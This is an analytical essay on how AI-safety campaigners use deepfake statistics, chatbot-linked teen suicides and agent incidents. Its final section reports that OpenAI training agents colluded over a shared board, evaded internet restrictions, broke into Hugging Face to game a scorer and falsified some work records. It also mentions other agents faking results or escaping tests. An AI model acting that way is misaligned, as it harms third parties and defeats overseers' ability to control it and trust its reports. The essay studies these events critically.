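Both organisations opened by saying that deepfake sexual content rose by over 400 per cent and deepfake fraud by 3,000 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Neither gave a starting number, so a 400 per cent rise could mean that one video became five or that a million became five million.

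Miotti and Wasil took the 400 per cent figure from *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by Home Security Heroes. Euronews (2023) describes Home Security Heroes as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud, and says its analysts studied 95,820 deepfake videos, 98 per cent of them pornographic. An independent researcher made a separate count for WIRED, whose article is reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The 35 largest sites for pornographic deepfakes received 73,000 uploads in 2022 and 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023, a rise of 54 per cent. At that pace, the total for 2023 would have reached about 150,000, roughly double the 2022 total.

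The two counts cannot measure the same thing. A 400 per cent rise from 73,000 would have meant 365,000 new videos in 2023, but the WIRED researcher found only about 245,000 from the previous seven years combined. Home Security Heroes must have started from a far smaller number. Both counts show rapid growth, and the campaign used the one with the larger increase.

Figures from this report also changed as people passed them on. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, writes that the number of deepfake videos rose from 14,678 in 2021 to 95,820 in 2023, and that the 2023 figure was 550 per cent higher than in 2019. But the rise from 14,678 to 95,820 is itself about 550 per cent, so the smaller number is almost certainly the 2019 count with the wrong year attached. FactCheckNI, which examined a Northern Irish politician's use of the same report, says she gave the 550 per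 cent rise as covering 2019 to 2023.

The 3,000 per cent rise comes from a press release by Onfido (2023), a company that sells identity checks. Onfido says it saw 31 times as many deepfakes in its clients' checks as a year earlier, but not how many it saw in that earlier year. In the same release, it launched a new "Fraud Lab" to deal with the problem. It also says that simple fraud made up 80 per cent of all attacks, and that most attempts to fool its video checks consisted of playing a video on another screen and filming it.

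These were also attempts that Onfido caught during identity checks. The campaign's phrase, *deepfake fraud*, suggests people losing money, as the engineering firm Arup did in Hong Kong. Onfido's figure does not cover video calls with fake finance chiefs or advertisements with fake prime ministers. *Scam alert*, from the British consumer group Which?, is more careful and refers to deepfake "attempts at identity fraud". The OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is less careful and at one point reports a 3,000 per cent increase in "fraud attempts" of any kind.

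Other companies' figures suggest what the missing starting number might have been. ASIS International reports that deepfakes rose from 0.2 to 2.6 per cent of identity fraud in the United States in little over a year. That is a thirteenfold increase, or 1,200 per cent, but other methods still accounted for more than 97 per cent of identity fraud. By 2024 deepfakes made up 7 per cent of identity fraud worldwide and forged documents made up half, according to figures from the verification company Sumsub in Carrier Management (2024). Entrust, which bought Onfido, eventually published a rate in *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes*, equivalent to about 105,000 attempts in 2024. All these companies sell protection against deepfakes, so a campaigner should prefer police or regulators' figures for money lost where they are available.

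Percentage increases from small starting numbers can mislead even when the source is good. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, received 199 reports of AI-generated material in 2024 and 426 in 2025. Over the same period, Holyrood reports, images of children under three went from five to 92. Reports rose by 114% and images of children under three by 1,740%. Anyone who saw only the percentages would badly misjudge the relative size of the two categories. Giving the counts, "from five to 92", is just as shocking, and nobody can accuse the speaker of hiding anything.

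The campaign could have made a sound but less dramatic claim about fraud, which is that a company that sells identity checks caught 31 times as many deepfakes as the year before, though deepfakes were still a small part of the fraud it saw.

### The dispute over motives

In February 2026, ControlAI's adviser Gabriel Alfour published *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI and extinction. Alfour (2026) complains that experts told safety groups to avoid the topic of extinction and work on "current issues". He says the deepfake campaign was one of several short ones that ControlAI ran "to get things going funding-wise" before it raised the money for a long campaign about extinction.

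One reader replied that he was glad ControlAI had stopped working on deepfakes, because campaigns on current issues often become dishonest scaremongering. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then said it had. He thought the campaign page made deepfakes out to be a much bigger problem than they are, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered no real arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mostly wanted to slow AI down. If AI posed no risk of extinction, he said, regulating it heavily because of deepfakes would obviously do more harm than good.

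Alfour replied that the arguments were in the policy report linked from the campaign page, and that the page itself included several in plain language: deepfakes make identity theft and scams easier, they put people into pornography without their consent, and anyone with a photograph online is exposed. He added that most people find the pornography morally abhorrent whether or not they have heard of extinction risk. He asked which words had exaggerated the problem and invited Habryka to set out his case on costs and benefits. Neither of them discussed where the percentages came from.

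Habryka is right about the statistics but wrong about the arguments. The policy paper contains long arguments and replies to objections about free speech and *watermarking* (hiding a signal in AI-made images so that people can identify them). Habryka's guess about motives is harder to judge. Alfour's remark about funding is a partial admission, but people can run a campaign partly for the money and still believe in it.

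Alfour's position also has a problem. In the same exchange, he says many people think it is dishonest to believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear. The deepfake pages would not meet that standard. He might accept this, since he says the part of his essay that mentions the deepfake campaign is mainly about not running more campaigns like it.

### Whether a campaigner must say why she is campaigning

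A hidden motive doesn't make an argument false. A law that would protect schoolgirls from faked nudes would do so whatever its supporters think about superintelligence. Most coalitions contain people who want the same thing for different reasons.

Disclosing a motive matters more when the motive may have shaped the request. Imagine a temperance society that wants to end all drinking. It doesn't need to mention that aim when it campaigns for breath tests on drivers. But if it asks Parliament to make breweries liable for every crash, MPs would want to know that it would like the breweries to close anyway, because they rely on it to have weighed the costs to breweries, and it doesn't count those as costs.

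ControlAI's proposal was nearer to the second case. A campaigner can test herself by asking whether she would still want the same law if she were sure that AI could never cause a catastrophe. If so, she need not disclose her other worries. Otherwise, she has left out part of her reason for the law, and legislators cannot weigh it. ControlAI may well have passed this test, since groups with no interest in superintelligence also wanted developers to be liable, but the people it lobbied had no way to check.

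Victims whose accounts appear in a campaign, and organisations that lend their names to it, have a stronger claim to be told what else the campaign is for. The policy paper quotes Francesca Mani, one of the New Jersey girls, who was fifteen and had spoken to NBC News about what happened to her.

If a campaign discloses its concern about larger AI risks, a women's organisation might stay away, or a journalist might write about the "doomsday group" behind the bill. But these are uncomfortable reasons for silence, because they imply that people would act differently if they knew. A sentence such as "We also work on larger risks from AI, and we think this law would help with those too" would usually be enough. The Future of Life Institute's note to editors came close to that, and the coalition kept growing.

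### The laws that followed

In April 2024 the British government announced a new offence of creating sexual deepfakes, and ControlAI added the announcement to its press list. The bill that was to contain the offence fell when the prime minister called an election the next month. Parliament eventually made creating sexual deepfakes a crime in England and Wales through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, after pressure from Baroness Owen, one of ControlAI's 63. These measures punish the person who makes the picture. Holyrood noted that Scots law still had no specific offence of creating a sexual deepfake, and the Scottish government later said it would consult on introducing one.

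Around the turn of 2026, people began using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Pauline McNeill's Scottish Parliament motion, *Restricting Grok AI and Urgent Regulatory Action* (2026), cites criminal imagery of girls as young as eleven. X responded by limiting the feature to paying subscribers, which the UK government called "insulting" to victims. Ministers brought the creation offence into force within weeks, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X.

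No earlier deepfake scandal had given safety advocates a better opening, because the tool's owner, xAI, was also racing to build the most powerful AI. But the government's response dealt with the images and the platform that spread them, and did not address the training of xAI's next model.

A separate British measure does concern the models themselves. It lets designated bodies, including AI developers and child protection organisations, test whether models can produce images of child abuse. Safety advocates want something similar for dangerous abilities such as hacking. But this law covers only one kind of image, and it lets these bodies test a model without giving them the power to stop its release.

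In December 2024, Encode, which had joined the deepfake coalition as Encode Justice, petitioned with Americans for Responsible Innovation for two narrower US bills. Neither requires developers to make their models safe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025, requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes. 404 Media calls it the first federal law to confront the problem, but also reports critics' fears that it will chill legitimate speech. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. It passed the Senate in 2024 and again in January 2026, after the Grok pictures.

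The NO FAKES Act, which sponsors reintroduced in revised form in 2026, would go further and cover unauthorised copies of anyone's voice or likeness. Gadget Review's *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes* says that people could sue anyone who knowingly creates or profits from a copy, and platforms that knowingly host one. SAG-AFTRA supports the bill. OpenAI, YouTube and IBM also support it, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. OpenAI is racing to build more powerful AI and would be unlikely to endorse the bill if it expected the bill to slow that work.

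The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes. The EU also amended its AI Act in July 2026, and from 2 December, according to the National Law Review, the Act will ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Of these laws, the amended Act comes closest to what ControlAI asked for, because its prohibitions apply to companies that put an AI system on the market as well as to those who use it. But a developer can comply by blocking one kind of output and still build a more capable model.

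None of these laws limits the development of advanced AI. Legislators adopted the parts of the proposal that dealt with pictures and platforms, but mostly left out the duties on developers and compute providers, which might have helped against a catastrophe. The laws are progress for the girls in New Jersey, but AI safety advocates see them as a diversion.

The campaign's effect on the legislators' own views is less clear. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP on ControlAI's list, has since given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence. McNeill, who is on the same list, put forward a motion about sexual images in 2026. Lake may have moved from worrying about deepfakes to worrying about superintelligence because of the deepfake campaign, or because ControlAI later met him to talk directly about extinction.

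## Using deaths linked to chatbots

Nobody disputed that the New Jersey girls were harmed or that software had made the pictures. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is a far worse harm, but the chatbot's part in it is much less certain. Campaigners often blur allegations, findings and settlements, which are distinct in the public record. An *allegation* is what one side says happened, and a *finding* is what a judge or jury decides happened. A *settlement* ends a case by agreement, usually before any finding.

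### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented companions. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders. According to the Associated Press (2026), she alleged that the chatbot pulled him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide.

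The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, saying that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech (Brittain, 2025). She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025), but let the wrongful death claim and most others continue.

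At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway made no finding about why Setzer died. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law were careful to describe the points they had won as "sufficiently alleged".

No jury heard the evidence, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. KEYT reports that the defendants settled four other cases at the same time, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are secret, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A campaigner can accurately say that Setzer's mother blamed the chatbot and that the companies settled, but not that a court agreed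 with her.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Tech Justice Law (2025), one of the firms representing them, says that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam in planning his suicide.

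Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the parents also allege OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, but used this ability to block requests for copyrighted material and not conversations about self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing on GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a week to launch ahead of Google.

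OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's death was a tragedy but "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, adds that the company blamed his "improper use", since its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Outsiders cannot check either side's reading of the conversations, because the full logs are under seal.

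This case is still open. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it to eleven others in February and put all twelve on hold until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By August the judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More families sued in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (late 2026) reports that the families are still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

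### What caused a single death, and what population figures add

Showing that a chatbot caused a death requires showing that the person would otherwise have lived. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Adam without the chatbot. The logs record what he wrote and what ChatGPT replied, which is more than investigators usually have, but both sides can use the same entries. OpenAI presents ChatGPT's hundred referrals as evidence that it offered Adam help. The Raines can answer that the referrals show ChatGPT detected the danger a hundred times and still continued the conversation.

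Suicide also rarely has a single cause. A chatbot might have contributed to a death alongside illness, isolation or medication. A California jury would ask whether the product was a substantial factor in the harm, which it can be without being the only cause, so OpenAI could lose even if everything it says about Adam's history is true.

Adding up cases doesn't solve the problem. In a memorandum supporting the petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted, the plaintiffs' lawyers said ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users had the same suicide rate as the country, about 9,500 of them would still die by suicide each year, and some would have told the chatbot first. If it raised the risk by 1 per cent, there would be about 95 more deaths, too few to notice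 in a national total of about 49,000 that changes by hundreds from year to year.

The largest relevant figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show whether talking to ChatGPT left them better or worse off. In a survey published in JAMA Network Open the next month, about 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those had found it helpful, though people can find advice helpful even when it is bad for them.

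Other researchers have looked for harm more directly. In a four-week trial in 2025, MIT and OpenAI researchers found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more. In 2026, psychiatrists in Aarhus, Denmark, reported that they had searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use might have made them worse, mostly by reinforcing delusions. They could only find patients whose chatbot use a clinician had recorded.

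This evidence makes it plausible that chatbots harm some vulnerable people, but it gives no estimate of how many have died. Sudden changes in access to chatbots may provide better evidence. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Researchers with access to the company's records could compare people who had relied on that model with similar people who had not, using an outcome more common than death, such as emergency department visits.

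### From Setzer's death to catastrophe

AI safety advocates mostly cite these deaths as early failures of control. In September 2025, Nate Soares of MIRI told the Guardian that Adam Raine's case showed an early form of a problem that would become catastrophic in smarter systems. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, makes the same argument at greater length in an essay for a collection about resilience in the age of AI. Miller (2026) opens with Setzer's last conversation and ends by calling for proper testing of advanced models before release.

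Miller assumes that the chatbot caused the death. He presents its replies as fact, never mentions the lawsuit, and later writes of "the same flaws that killed him". He also omits an earlier exchange, reported by the New York Times in 2024, in which the character told Setzer not to talk like that and said it wouldn't let him hurt himself. The essay refers to a model released in February 2026, so Miller was evidently still revising it after the settlement and could have said that the case had ended without a finding.

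Miller does argue for his next claim, that nobody at Character.AI wanted this outcome and that AI systems often do what their makers don't want because their behaviour emerges from training. He quotes Amodei's admission that developers do not understand how their systems work. That is a fair point about neural networks in general, but the families suing OpenAI explain their cases very differently. Their lawyers allege that the company designed ChatGPT to foster dependency by remembering intimate details, acting like a human and flattering users. If they are right, OpenAI built roughly what it meant to build and neglected the danger. Miller's claim that the behaviour surprises the maker is uncomfortably close to OpenAI's defence that Adam's use was "unforeseeable".

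The Raine case would have supported this step better. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A campaigner can cite the company's own acknowledgment as evidence of a failure of control without taking a position on what caused Adam's death.

Miller then argues that negligence can't be the whole explanation, because lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators have given companies every reason to fix the problem. But companies also have reasons not to fix it, since a companion chatbot that people find hard to leave is good for business, and so is launching before a rival. Character.AI also stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a remedy that needed no scientific advance.

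Miller then turns to government testing and Google's failure to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. He supports this charge with dates and a protest letter from sixty parliamentarians, but he overstates what companies committed to in Seoul in 2024, which was only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". He doesn't connect any of this to Setzer's death. Character.AI had not signed the Seoul commitments, and a test before release could easily miss a failure that develops over ten months of conversation.

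Miller moves from Setzer's death to catastrophe by asking what hope we have of controlling an AI more capable than any human if we can't reliably stop a chatbot from telling a fourteen-year-old to kill himself. He assumes that control gets harder as systems become more capable. It may, but a more capable chatbot might also be better at recognising a child in distress. Setzer's death, like other present harms, can't show that AI could do civilisation-scale damage, so Miller relies on warnings from Hinton and other pioneers, and on the 5 per cent median from a survey of AI researchers. (He calls it the chance of extinction, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment.) The weight of those opinions doesn't depend on Setzer's death.

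A careful speaker would say that parents allege ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide, that OpenAI denies it, and that the company accepts its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That would be one modest piece of evidence that developers release systems they can't fully control.

Eight American state attorneys general have since used suicides and runaway agents to support the same legal argument, without claiming that the first lead to the second. They accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, in lawsuits filed on 14 October 2026 and described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their examples include suicide, dangerous medical advice and the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa adds a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Both kinds of harm can show that the company's assurances were unreliable. These are still allegations,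 and a company found to have misled its customers could respond by making weaker claims about safety.

### Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation"

The best-known evidence that such deaths raise interest in regulation is a comparison of Google searches in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by Seismic Foundation staff. It covers worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, with a peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after three deaths made the news: a Belgian man's in April 2023, Setzer's in October 2024 and Raine's in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the news of Raine's death, then rose too.

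The pattern is striking, but it rests on one episode. The news about Setzer also led people to search for "AI suicide", apparently without a comparable rise in searches about regulation. Google's index is relative, so "near zero" means low compared with the highest peak on the chart and could still be a lot of searches. August 2025 was also a busy month for AI news, with OpenAI releasing GPT-5 and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models taking effect.

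The index doesn't show who was searching or why. A parent who searched for "AI regulation" that week may have wanted to know whether anyone checks chatbots for children, without thinking about superintelligence. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August, which might be a sign of transfer, but Trippenbach and colleagues treat the rise as a by-product of the suicide story. They date it to mid-August, but the Raines did not sue until the 26th, so either the date is imprecise or something else started the rise.

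The authors acknowledge that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation, and they would prefer long-running surveys and records of donations or membership. They still conclude that campaigners should begin with harms like these, based on this and other evidence, including a message test. They hope anger about suicides will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and transparency, all of which could later apply to catastrophic risks. They also warn that the effort may get no further than age limits and parental controls.

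### What companies and governments changed

Mostly it has stalled there, as the main responses show. The two American bills appear as their sponsors introduced them.

| Response | What it does | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's limits, November 2025 | Stops under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters | One company's companion product |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Makes operators disclose that a chatbot is not human where users might be misled, keep a protocol for suicidal users, and remind minors to take breaks; lets injured users sue | Companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that general ones may count; not the development of advanced AI |
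| GUARD Act, US Senate bill, October 2025 | Would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks | Chatbots that act as companions; not advanced AI development |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate bill, September 2025 | Would let people sue developers over defective AI systems | All AI systems, including the most advanced, but chiefly after harm has happened |
| British plan, February 2026 | Would apply the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, which covers encouraging suicide, to all chatbots | What chatbots produce for users; not how companies develop advanced AI |

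OpenAI made its own changes, which Thubron attributes to the Raines' lawsuit. It no longer allows ChatGPT to discuss suicide with users under 18. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, but this rule affects only its conversations with minors.

The AI LEAD Act is the measure in the table closest to what Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, because liability would give every developer a reason to test more carefully. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe so large that nobody could sue afterward.

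California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is poor evidence that deaths linked to chatbots lead to rules for advanced AI. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it two weeks before he signed SB 243. But it came out of an earlier fight over catastrophic risk, and legislators were working on it months before the Raines sued.

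The record in Washington is a little more suggestive of a link between these deaths and legislation on catastrophic risk. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Within two weeks, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to federal evaluation, including for loss of control. In October they introduced the GUARD Act. But they had already proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023, so the parents' testimony can hardly have given them the idea.

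### What campaigners owe the families

The World Health Organization and the Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, publish guidelines for reporting suicide. They advise writers to leave out the method, avoid dramatic language or blaming a single cause, and tell readers where to find help, because careless coverage can lead vulnerable people to imitate a death. The guidelines are for journalists, but an essay or speech can have the same effect. In the first paragraph, Miller names the method, describes the boy's final minutes and offers a single explanation. The Associated Press report on the settlement includes a short note on where to find help. In the United States people can call or text 988, and in Britain they can ring the Samaritans on 116 123.

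Accuracy depends mostly on verbs. Writing "killed" or "told him to" presents a family's allegation as fact, and a reader can spot this by checking whether "allege" or the company's reply is missing. Small mistakes are also a warning sign. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) gives the wrong year for Raine's death, and one caption in the Seismic paper misspells his surname. His parents would notice these mistakes, even though they don't affect any argument.

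Garcia and the Raines have chosen to speak in public, so a campaigner may report what they said without asking them. If she wants to build a campaign around either family's child, she should still ask, tell the family that the campaign is about extinction, and accept a refusal. If she can't say which relative agreed, and to what, she probably never asked. One family's consent doesn't cover another's, and even families suing the same company can want different things. The Raines, for example, opposed having the cases joined.

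She also needs to know what the parents want. Matthew Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. The company eventually removed that model from its consumer app and went on to build much stronger ones. Raine also told the senators that Altman had spoken of releasing AI and learning from feedback while the stakes were relatively low. Raine asked who they were low for. A safety advocate can quote his criticism of how companies release AI without stretching his meaning.

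Other parents' views would lend little support to a pause. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his parents are among those who sued OpenAI in October. They want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His father, Charbel, also said that AI "is beneficial to humanity" and will help to cure cancer. A campaigner who uses Mathias's story to argue for halting AI development should tell her audience about his father's view.

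## Using incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

Of the four kinds of case, only agent incidents show AI systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them, as AI safety advocates predict. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had set an exercise broke into another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI had told them which method counted and tried to keep them off the internet. By contrast, a swindler has to ask for a deepfake, and a chatbot that talks to a suicidal teenager is responding to his messages.

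The break-in was only a partial loss of control, because OpenAI was able to shut the agents down once its staff worked out what was happening. A campaigner who uses the case needs to know how long it took to stop them and what they were trying to do.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an agent in training that needed a file it could not reach. On 12 May the agent left a note in an internal service that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

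On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. After discovering that agents had taken control of the service, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had still not understood that agents were passing messages to each other, or why it mattered.

By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages and had used a previously unknown flaw to find another way onto the internet. They collected login details that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code in 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and copied four private stores of code. Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out and told law enforcement. Fortune (2026) reports that all of this happened days before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July,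 after an alarm about further activity inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

In its defence, OpenAI says it had reduced the safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full hacking ability. It says most of the activity came from an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. It also says that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe, and that its customers' data was unaffected.

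### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI gave access to investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

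The ExploitGym test gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. ExploitGym's makers estimate that they unintentionally made 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks impossible to complete that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right code for any task. They held back from submitting these codes because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked.

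About 700 of the agents attacked a company largely to get around such a check, but OpenAI had never switched one on. Any of the agents could have handed in the code and received full marks.

The investigators could read the agents' *chains of thought*, the notes in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In these notes, agents identified the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined because it might help with the cheating or because other agents had asked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the board joined, but at least one refused. A reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes that agent describing another agent's actions as malicious.

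A campaigner should mention the inquiry's limits. It lasted six days and took place on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope and could remove anything that wasn't already public, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

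### Incidents at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of them, Mythos 5, had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *AISN #78* covers both companies under the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". "Escape" fits OpenAI's agents, which broke through barriers, but it fits Anthropic's models less well if their tests lacked barriers because of a setup mistake.

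OpenAI's carelessness can't explain what happened at Anthropic. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. By the end of the summer, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period.

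### Loss of control, bad security or chasing a score

Commentators have explained the break-in as an early loss of control, as poor security, and as the result of systems pursuing a test score. These explanations lead to different predictions, and some of the evidence is already available.

If poor security was to blame, better isolation and monitoring should end the problem, and OpenAI certainly had plenty to improve. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the breach to poor incident response. If the staff on call had stopped the test on 27 June, it would have ended two weeks before the breach.

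OpenAI did make repairs in early July, but its agents were back on the internet within days. On September 20, an agent in a training run again got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. A defender of the security explanation can fairly reply that OpenAI had still not applied every known precaution, but poor security doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI itself concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

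If the agents were chasing a score, they should misbehave mostly where honest work can't succeed, and drop anything that doesn't help. METR's findings fit this well. The misbehavior usually began with impossible tasks, and activity at Hugging Face declined partly because the agents found nothing there about the scorer and partly because a large batch of runs ended abruptly. Score-chasing explains less well why some agents ruined their own chances in order to run experiments for the others. But many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they gave up little, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. OpenAI had also trained that model while the earlier message board was open, which may have taught it that such boards were useful.

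An early loss of control should look worse than either, with agents hiding what they were doing from people, resisting attempts to stop them and continuing when the likely harm was greater. The evidence that agents hide their actions from people is weaker than it first appeared. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. But in the cases METR saw, the agents always wrote in their notes that the target was the automated scorer, never a human.

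The agents also put up little resistance. When Hugging Face cancelled their stolen logins, some wrote that access had stopped working and that they would wait. However, agents running on a related model regained control of OpenAI's internal service on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. No one knows whether any of them would have gone ahead if people were likely to be badly hurt, and the agreed scope excluded that question.

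The explanations are compatible, which many arguments about the incident overlook. AI safety advocates have said for years that control would fail because a system pursued a goal by means its makers had ruled out. "It was only trying to pass the test" describes that mechanism, so it doesn't refute them. But it is also a reason for calm, because there are ordinary remedies for it, such as removing impossible tasks and not rewarding cheating. The break-in is not evidence of whether those remedies will keep working on more capable systems, but it does show that a large group of agents will act together against instructions they have understood, which was much less certain before July.

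### Getting the story right

The AI broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a hacking exercise with safeguards switched off. Saying only that "an AI attacked a company" leaves out those conditions, but "it happened in a test" makes the break-in sound as harmless as Anthropic's staged blackmail test.

People also misdescribe what the agents were trying to do. Fortune wrote in July that they broke in "to steal the answers", which was a reasonable reading before METR reported. In another article that month, Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. But agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was out of bounds. The chains of thought also don't support the claim that the agents wanted to be free. A speaker can report what the agents wrote and did without claiming to know what, if anything, they wanted.

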